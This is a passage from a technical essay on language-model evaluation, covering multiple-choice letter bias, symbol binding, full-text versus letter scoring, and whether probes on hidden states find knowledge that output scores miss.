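| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

In the original order Llama 30B is 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. When every right answer is A, it is ahead.

A model may favour option A because of its letter or because it comes first in the list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the letter was the main cause. The researchers computed the model's accuracy for each letter and found a standard deviation across letters of 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might come first, only reduced this to 5.1, while removing them and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0.

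The evidence is weaker for the open models because the researchers removed the option letters and switched to scoring the options' full text at the same time. Without the letters, Llama 30B still had a pronounced bias towards certain positions, and the imbalance grew slightly in the larger Llama 2 models. Warning GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't help, and having it reason step by step helped only a little.

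The correction by Zheng and colleagues, called PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, a prior for the letter and a belief about the option it labels:

observed(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option under that letter)

The researcher estimates the prior over answer letters by rotating the options so that each one appears under each letter once, averaging each letter's log-probability over these runs, and applying softmax. Every option contributes equally to every letter's average, so the effect of the options' content cancels out.

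Suppose a question has two options and the second is right. The model gives A a probability of 0.61 and B 0.39. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.78 and B 0.22. It chooses A both times, so it seems not to know the answer. Averaging each letter's log probabilities over the two orders and rescaling gives a prior of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing the first result by this prior gives 0.61/0.70 = 0.87 for the wrong option and 0.39/0.30 = 1.30 for the right one. After rescaling, the right option has a probability of 0.60.

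Rotating a four-option question takes four runs, but the prior is similar enough across questions that the researcher can estimate it on about 5% of them and apply it to the rest, without knowing the right answers. The method assumes that the model's belief about an option does not depend on the option's position, which can only be roughly true.

Later studies still find the bias, but its direction varies. *SCOPE* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash and the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D. In that study, the average score over all four positions was very close to the ordinary score because the right answers were already spread about evenly over the letters. A letter bias can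 therefore change the answers to individual questions while barely affecting a benchmark's total score.

In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from research papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions, C for 12, and A and B for 8 each. On a separate development set, asking each question with its options in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed. These studies show that the bias persists, but they used different models and questions, so they don't show how much it has shrunk since 2023.

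### Knowing the answer but not its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to identify the right option and the letter that belongs to it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call the second ability symbol binding. GPT-3 lacked this ability in one of their examples, where it answered "A" when A was pizza and still answered "A" after the options were reordered and A was French beans.

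To test whether a model can match each answer letter to its option, researchers asked each question with the options in every possible order and counted how often the model chose its most frequent option. A model that always picks the same option scores 100%, even if that option is wrong. A model that always answers "A" scores 25% with four options, because each option is under A in a quarter of the orders. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 stayed close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as Codex and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on code and on following instructions, respectively.

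The researchers then gave the models five worked examples and compared letter scoring with full-text scoring, in which the model doesn't see the list of options and the researcher scores the words of each option. The full-text figures come from the best of three ways of adjusting for length and phrase frequency.

| Test | GPT-3, full text | GPT-3, letters | InstructGPT, full text | InstructGPT, letters |
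|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 |

On OpenBookQA, instruction training raised GPT-3's full-text score by 1 point and its letter score by 36. The training is unlikely to have taught the model that much school science, so much of the gain probably came from learning to use the letters. If so, GPT-3's letter score of 41.4% was a poor measure of what it had stored. The full-text score isn't a tight lower bound on stored knowledge either, since InstructGPT scored 58.4% with full text and about 77% with letters.

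In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test of binding alone. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested named the colour correctly 100% of the time when asked for the word, so a wrong letter can't be due to missing knowledge. They also ran the task on versions of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved during training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100%, even though some of these versions were still poor at harder tests. If a model fails this task, its letter score on a science exam is almost useless as a measure of how much science it knows.

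They also traced how the answer letter forms inside an instruction-tuned version of Olmo. They copied the hidden state at the last token from a run in which the right letter was, for example, B into a run in which it was A. Copying it at layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the answer, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for most of the effect. To follow the process from layer to layer, they applied the output layer to earlier hidden states. When the prompt labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the letters A, B, C and D scored highest at first, even though they weren't in the prompt, and the right letters overtook them only at layer 29. A model that makes this switch poorly would fail on unusual labels while doing well on ordinary ones.

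*When Models Decide and When They Bind* found a similar order of events with linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Right after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the probe at that point still identified the chosen option's place in the list but not its new letter. Probes just before the answer identified the letter. A model can therefore choose the right option but attach the wrong letter, though the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

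### Full text or letters?

The choice between the two formats still makes a large difference. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared them on 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without worked examples. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Test | Letters | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
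| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| Winogrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

These models appear to barely beat chance on HellaSwag when scored only by answer letters, and to know little school science when scored only by full answer text. Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tasks. A question such as "Which of the following is renewable?" makes little sense without the list of answers, while HellaSwag items require continuing a text, which models learn to do in pre-training. Worked examples narrowed the gap between the two formats, but even ten often did not close it.

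The task can't be the whole explanation, because StoryCloze is also a continuation task, and InstructGPT scored 97.6% on it with letters, 15 points more than with full text. A model that matches letters to answers well, and has seen a few examples, can apparently judge continuations in either format.

This helps explain why small or early models tend to look better on full text and stronger ones on letters. Full-text scoring needs only next-token probabilities, which even a weak language model has learned to produce. The letter format also requires the model to bind each option to its letter, and a model that can't do this scores near chance whatever it knows. A model that can do it benefits from letters because it can compare the options with one another and doesn't have to find the right answer's wording probable. Robinson and colleagues give the example of identifying a quotation from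 *Macbeth*, where the right answer may score too low on full text because Shakespeare's phrasing is so unusual. Codex did better with letters than with full text on all but four of 20 datasets, by 9.7 points on average.

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, defines both the letter format and the full-text format so that researchers can compare small base models with larger ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed this standard, scoring each model both ways and keeping the better result. If a developer used only the letter format to track a model through pre-training, its measured knowledge could jump suddenly when it learned to use the letters. Keeping the better score avoids this, but the higher of two noisy scores is slightly too high on average. Full-text scoring still doesn't work for options such as "none of the above".

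Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose the format for each question. This raised scores by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7 on Winogrande over the better single format. They interpret the gain as ability that a fixed format hides. But by their description, the classifier's input includes the position of the right answer. If a model tends to pick A, the classifier can choose the letter format whenever A is correct, which raises the score without showing any ability. The smallest Qwen 3 model rose from 52.9% to 81.2% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%. Such a large gain from near chance looks more like an effect of the leaked answer position than evidence of hidden ability.

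### When the reply doesn't start with the answer

Many evaluations read the probabilities of A to D for the first token of the reply, but a chat model may begin with other words. If it would write "My answer is C", its first token is "My", and the letters get little of the probability. Their ranking by probability at that point may have little to do with the letter the model would go on to write.

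*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent the answers that instruction-tuned models write. The scores also showed more letter bias than the written answers and depended more on the prompt's format. According to the study, the mismatch is especially concerning on sensitive topics, because the first-token method records a choice even when the model refuses to answer.

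*Look at the Text* (2024) gives MMLU scores based on the first token and on the written answer. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by first token, not far above chance, and 50.8% by written answer. Llama 2 7B rose from 34.9% to 43.1%, while Mistral 7B hardly changed, from 53.2% to 53.6%. Because the mismatch varied greatly between models, a researcher has to check it for each one.

Researchers can correct for the effect of answer format by reading the answer the model writes. This suits a study of how a chat model behaves, but it complicates a study of what the model represents, because a model that writes out its reasoning first may work out an answer that its hidden states didn't contain when the question ended.

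### Right answers without the question

These distortions mostly lower scores, except for a letter bias that happens to favor the correct answers, but the answer options themselves can raise scores. Tamborrino and colleagues found that RoBERTa could pick the right SWAG ending more than 60% of the time without the opening sentence, and the largest GPT-3 got 43.5% on HellaSwag with only neutral text in place of the opening. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reports that HellaSwag has the highest known accuracy without the question. In HellaSwag, as in SWAG, a language model wrote only the wrong endings, so models can recognize them by their style.

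On HellaSwag, full-text scoring also has its biggest advantage over letter scoring. Part of that advantage may come from the style of the endings, since full-text scoring directly rewards natural wording. The paper recommends producing all the options in the same way and using contrast sets, which are pairs of items where changing the question changes the right answer, as in Niven and Kao's balanced test.

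A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using some of the knowledge the item is meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of an item whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes some of that knowledge. To separate the two cases, the researchers have three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They flag an item only if the models' majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

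Reasoning before answering does not seem to make models exploit such clues much more, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. Longer reasoning also added very little without the question.

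A researcher should report a model's accuracy on the answer options alone alongside its full score, but can't subtract one from the other to find how much the model knows. If a model scores 45% with only the options and 70% with the question included, the options alone can explain at most 45 points of the full score, because the model may still have used real knowledge on many of the items it could have guessed.

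## Do hidden states hold answers that the output scores miss?

When a model picks the wrong option, a probe can often recover the right one from the hidden states. Many researchers conclude that language models know more than their answers show. That conclusion holds only if the probe didn't learn the answers from its labels and a better use of the output scores wouldn't have worked equally well. For example, a model that is strongly biased towards "yes" can answer "yes" every time even though its scores separate true statements from false ones.

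### Predicting a model's mistakes

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions in their own words, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. It mattered a great deal which token they probed. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the hidden state at "Hartford" is more useful than the one at the end. These are the AUCs for two of the models on trivia (TriviaQA), on sentences with pronouns that invite gender stereotypes (Winobias) and on mathematics:

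| Predictor of a right answer | Mistral 7B: trivia / Winobias / maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia / Winobias / maths |
|---|---|---|
| Best output-based score | 0.75 / 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.63 / 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.93 / 0.95 |

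The probe at the answer itself beat every output-based score by 0.04 to 0.33 AUC. But a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already had an AUC of 0.72 or more. This probe was presumably predicting whether the model could answer the question correctly. AUC here compares answers to different questions, so a probe can score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

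In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a signal of this kind is specific to the model. They used a model's hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, then made the same prediction from another model's hidden states. The other model's states worked about as well on maths questions, and on factual questions in two of three cases. One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. When only one of two models was right, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths. These probes therefore mostly detect how hard a question is, with a small contribution from the model's own memory.

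Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes usually beat chance but rarely beat the best logit-based score, except between tasks that needed similar skills. The information that transferred between tasks was therefore largely available from the output already.

Orgad and colleagues' best evidence for hidden answers comes from a different test, in which they sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the one it rated most likely to be right. The probe can't rely on question difficulty here, since it is the same for all 30 answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, mainly those where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its samples. They compared the probe's picks with a random pick, a majority vote and the model's usual answer, but not with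 the answer that had the highest P(True).

### Ranking the answers to a single question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge so that question difficulty drops out altogether. They formed every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. For any method of scoring answers,

K = (pairs where the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

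K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states has a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B and a probe on its hidden states scored six candidates:

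| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
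| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. P(True) scores the correct answer higher in five of them. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and K counts a tie as a miss. The probe gets all eight pairs right even though it gives "Volvo" a probability of only 0.08, because K depends only on the order of the scores.

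The full study used about 1,700 questions and three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each question asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and had a larger model from another family grade them. For 64% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was correct, so they added the correct answer to the candidates.

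The probe was a linear classifier that received the model's hidden state after the model had processed a question and a proposed answer. Its 2,000 training questions shared no facts with the test questions. The researchers chose training questions that the model usually got right, and paired its correct answer to each with a wrong answer it had also produced. Without this pairing, the probe might have learned to recognise topics the model knows well instead of telling correct answers from wrong ones.

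The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four relations. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based score, as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best output-based score in every case. Llama's gap is so small because of P(True), since the other two scores were much further behind the probe.

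For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy modestly. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% when choosing from the 1,000 samples by probability and 23.7% when choosing with the probe. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time.

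The probe can't have learned from the labels who makes a particular bus, so this is better evidence of stored knowledge than most probe results. But it could have learned general clues from them. For example, the question about the Volvo B58 contains the word "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the correct answer, but the recorded answer here was "Volvo Buses", so this question stayed in. A classifier that saw only the text might also have ranked the two Volvo answers above the others.

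Another possible clue, how probable the model finds each answer, doesn't explain the probe's lead. The probe could have learned to use this clue because the correct answers in training were the model's usual ones, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. But if the probe relied on probability, it should have done about as well as the probability itself, and it did much better.

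### Two probes, one for the right option and one for the chosen option

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the same gap in ordinary tests. They took the hidden state at the last token before the model names an option, and trained two linear classifiers on it. The knowledge probe predicts the right option. The prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. The table compares the accuracy of the model's own choices with that of the knowledge probe:

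| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age stereotypes | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religious stereotypes | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths, with options) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
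| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The gap between probes and answer scoring nearly vanishes on MMLU and ARC, which test knowledge. If the models stored many facts that their answers failed to express, the gap on these tests should be larger. The large gains are on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where the models' errors follow a pattern that a probe could learn to correct from labelled examples.

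Park and colleagues attribute the gap to geometry. Each probe's weights define a set of directions in the space of hidden states. The angles between the two sets averaged 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 in the late layers, about the same as between random directions. Across eight tests, larger angles went with more disagreement between the model and the knowledge probe. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant. But the two probes train on the same hidden states with different labels, and the labels differ most on the tests where the model makes the most mistakes. The probes' weights would probably diverge on those tests even if the model had no hidden knowledge.

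### Changing the answer with KAPPA

Park and colleagues then used the two probes to change the model's answers. Their method, KAPPA, alters the hidden state by the smallest amount that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to α times the knowledge probe's scores:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(α · knowledge scores − prediction scores)

where the columns of W are the prediction probe's weights, one column per option. Suppose there are two options, the prediction scores are 1 and 3, and the knowledge scores are 2 and −1. With α = 1, the new prediction scores are 2 and −1, so the model should now choose the first option. In practice the researchers set α to 30 when they changed one layer and 10 when they changed several, which pushes the model much harder.

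Changes at six layers raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 76.8% on the age questions in BBQ. Qwen 2.5 gained 5.3 points on TruthfulQA, a quarter of its probe's gain. When Qwen wrote its answers to TruthfulQA without seeing options, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

These results show that the change to the hidden state affects the answer. They don't show where the knowledge came from, because KAPPA steers the model toward the knowledge probe's prediction and would raise accuracy just as well if the probe had learned everything from its labels. KAPPA can also lower accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3 14B got 63.5% without KAPPA, and its knowledge probe got 56.6%. Applying KAPPA at one layer brought the model closer to the probe and lowered its accuracy to 53.0%.

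### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked how much of such a gap requires access to hidden states. Their model reads premises and a conclusion, and answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. They used 600 arguments built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped nouns.

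Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its output scores still contained information about the correct answers, because the margin between the YES and NO scores had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. A linear probe on the model's hidden states had a higher AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

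The model chooses YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.5 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have 2.6 and 2.3. Both valid conclusions rank above the invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four. A threshold of 2.9 would classify them all correctly. The actual results were similar. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest was positive. Villuri and colleagues repeatedly fitted a single new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

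They got the same 81% without labelled examples by setting the threshold at the median margin, since they knew half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.9%, mostly by moving the average margin almost exactly to zero. An earlier correction for label bias, which measures the model's preference for one answer on an empty input, reached only 55.9%, evidently because the model's bias towards YES depended on having a real conclusion to judge.

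The pattern held more widely. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's ranking of valid and invalid conclusions changed much less. In larger models, the probe had little left to add:

| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
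| Accuracy of the margin with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (from unrounded figures) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers got worse for a mundane reason. In 113 of 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO.

Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one option order, meaning that it ranked nearly every valid conclusion below the invalid ones. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions, since reversing its sign would raise the AUC to 0.97, but it would take a few labelled examples to know that the sign needed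 reversing. This resembles the symbol-binding failures of earlier models, which could identify an option but still attach the wrong letter to it.

### Clues in the conclusion and in the wording

The probe's 0.964 shouldn't be taken as a measure of logical reasoning. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817 from the conclusion alone, because many false conclusions sound less plausible. False conclusions that use the same words as the true ones but swap the roles are a better test. On these, a probe scored 0.592 from the conclusion alone and 0.915 from the full argument.

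A second task was designed to remove plausibility as a cue. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. Each wrong position is the true end of another path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is right, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.5. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe on hidden states 0.58, so the probe found little information about correctness in the hidden states.

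For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe had an AUC of 0.70. This was the probe's largest lead in the study, on the task with the fewest clues. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the "hidden knowledge" in earlier research is already in the output logits, but their maze results suggest that this depends on the task. However, this result came from the smallest model, and neither AUC is high.

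They also tested the setting that Orgad and colleagues studied, where the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4B model under strict marking, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 on new kinds of argument, and the probe had 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which can be recognized from the text without the hidden states.

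Poor labels made the probe look better than it was. When the researchers labeled answers by matching keywords, the probe scored 0.856 on new data and seemed to detect a general sign of correctness. But those labels depended partly on the wording that the ten features measured, and the features scored 0.870 on them.

### How far a shifted threshold explains the other results

Whether the same explanation covers Inside-Out depends on which kinds of bias can affect K. Suppose a model's score for answer a to question q is

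score(q, a) = evidence(q, a) + c + d(q) + e(a)

where c is a general lean towards "yes", d(q) is a lean that varies by question, and e(a) is a preference for certain answers, such as famous names. The table shows which measures each term can change:

| Source of bias | Accuracy of yes-or-no answers | AUC over all questions | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, the same for every item | Yes | No | No |
| d(q), different for each question | Yes | Yes | No |
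| e(a), different for each answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fitted threshold corrects for c. K compares only answers to the same question, so c and d(q) cancel without any fitting. A shifted threshold therefore can't explain the gap in Inside-Out.

Gekhman and colleagues had also included the kind of baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend. They computed P(True) with a softmax over only two tokens, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. This P(True) rises with the margin between the two tokens, so both measures rank answers identically. The baseline brought the output-based K fairly close to the probe's for Llama, much as Villuri and colleagues would predict, but left a gap of 57% for Gemma.

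The gap doesn't seem to come from using different prompts for the two methods either. In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on hidden states from the prompt used to ask the model whether an answer is correct, and it performed about as well.

K does not account for e(a), the preference for certain answers. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, and some of that may reflect how often people write about BMW. Holtzman and colleagues' correction targets this bias by subtracting the score an answer gets without the question. P(True) might also improve with a different prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that it worked better on short answers when the model first saw several of its own attempts, while the prompt in Inside-Out showed only one proposed answer. Beating three output-based scores is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but the definition requires beating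 every output-based score.

The ten-feature baseline is probably a weaker objection to Inside-Out than to studies of longer answers, because Inside-Out's candidate answers are mostly names of people and companies, so few of them are likely to be fragments or half-finished sentences.

The threshold explanation is harder to rule out for Park and colleagues, because they compare the probe with the option the model chooses, and any bias can change that choice. To guard against a preference for certain letters, they tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one with the most balanced choices, and tested each question with its options in several orders. But they compared KAPPA only with the unmodified model, a method that adds a fixed direction to the hidden states, and a method that contrasts the predictions of different layers. They report no baseline that uses the probe's labelled examples to correct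 the model's own option scores.

Balancing the letters doesn't remove a bias against an option's content. In about half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't give enough information, so the right answer is "undetermined". Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time. If "undetermined" is right for 50 questions in 100 and Llama chooses it at most 27 times, it wrongly gives a definite answer to at least 23. It made about 40 errors per 100 questions on age and 32 on religion, so these answers account for more than half of the errors on both.

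The knowledge probes chose "undetermined" 38% to 51% of the time, much closer to the true share. Adding a constant to that option's score might have produced a good part of this improvement. How much depends on whether the score tends to be higher when that option is correct, which the accuracy figures can't show.

TruthfulQA may have a similar weakness. It asks about popular misconceptions, so the right option often rejects a common belief, and a probe trained on its labels could learn to prefer such options. When Park and colleagues applied directions learned on TruthfulQA to the age questions in BBQ, the model's agreement with the knowledge probe rose by 5.7 points. The model may represent truth similarly on both tests, or the probes may have learned to prefer cautious answers, which would help on both.

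The gap on TruthfulQA also shrank more slowly with model size than the gap in the logic task. The knowledge probe still led Qwen3 32B by 9.6 points. This doesn't conflict with the lead of 0.008 in the logic task, because the first lead is measured against the model's choices and the second against its margin.

### How much output counts as "the output"?

These comparisons use very little of what the output layer computes. *What do your logits know?* measured how much this matters in three models that process images as well as text. The researchers showed a model a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly revealed things that affect the answer, such as whether noise had spoiled the picture. A classifier given more of the highest logits could also predict properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the sphere's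 size and material.

The boundary between output and hidden states looks somewhat arbitrary once a classifier receives all the logits. A model typically has many more logits than numbers in its last hidden state, so the full set of logits generally determines that state, apart from a final rescaling. A linear classifier on all the logits could then do whatever a linear classifier on that state can do.

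So the claim that the output misses an answer must mean one of two things. Particular scores, such as P(True) or the margin between two letters, may miss an answer that the other logits contain, and better scoring can recover it. Or earlier layers may hold an answer that is lost by the last layer, in which case better scoring can't recover it.

### Judges, forecasters and tool users

In the comparison closest to a fair test so far, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, had 50 open models judge which of two answers from other models was better, using eight benchmarks. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Then they trained probes on the judges' hidden states to predict which answer people had preferred.

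On LLMBar, a benchmark built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, the averaged verdicts were right 45.6% of the time and the probe 84.6%. But always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe trained on this benchmark can easily learn that rule. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the hidden states, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels.

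On a subset balanced for length, a probe was 68.4% accurate and the judge's averaged verdict 48.2%. This suggests that the hidden states held information beyond length, but it doesn't show that the output lacked it. A verdict that mostly follows length will be right about half the time on a balanced subset, whatever else the judge's scores contain. A fairer test would compare the probe with the judge's margin after subtracting the effect of length.

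Across all eight benchmarks, the averaged verdicts were right 62.5% of the time and the probe 72.1%. The better length alone predicted people's preferences on a benchmark, the more the probe tended to gain over the judges' ordinary verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the benchmark where length predicted preferences worst, the probe did slightly worse than the averaged verdicts. It also had no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram take this pattern as a guide to when probing is worthwhile. The pattern also fits the view that probes gain most where they can learn from the labels to correct a simple bias.

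*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) fits the threshold explanation even better. A probe and the forecasting model's stated probabilities ranked forecasts equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated. Its average calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model, and forecasts that the model gave a probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. So the probe had no extra information about which forecasts were right, only a better scale for its scores. Fitting a curve to the stated probabilities might have corrected them as well.

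*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which scored summaries one at a time. Probes using a few dozen features extracted from the hidden states usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judges' reported scores did. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such advantage on their two tasks of this kind. Part of the difference may come from rounding, since a reported score can discard gradations that the output probabilities still contain.

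Other claims of a gap rest on unequal comparisons. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests to predict three labels describing the kind of help each request needs, such as whether it needs outside information or changes something in the world. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests. The same models did much worse when prompted to name the labels from four worked examples.

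But some labels follow conventions that would be hard for a model to guess. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking, even though the user may want to book one. With 1,600 examples, a probe can learn the conventions as well as the content, so its lead over answer scoring doesn't show that the hidden states already held the answers, as the labels define them, and the output scores missed them.

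### An experiment that would decide

To settle the question, someone would have to give the output scores the same help that the probes get. The questions from Inside-Out would suit this well, because K already removes the simplest biases. The researcher could train on three kinds of fact, such as authors, record labels and manufacturers, and test on marriages, so that clues peculiar to one kind of question would be less useful. Three classifiers would receive the same labelled answers and differ only in their input:

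| Input to the classifier | What it means if this does as well as the best probe |
|---|---|
| Output scores: the answer's log-probability with and without the question, its length, and the P(True) margin | The output held the answer, and the scores needed correcting |
| The text of the question and answer, without the model | The labels taught clues in the wording |
| The last hidden state only | The answer reached the output layer, but the usual scores missed it |

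The best probe can use any layer. If it still beats all three, earlier layers hold answers that are gone, or at least harder to read, by the time the model computes its output. A small lead would have to be interpreted cautiously, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can correct biases that one with four inputs can't.

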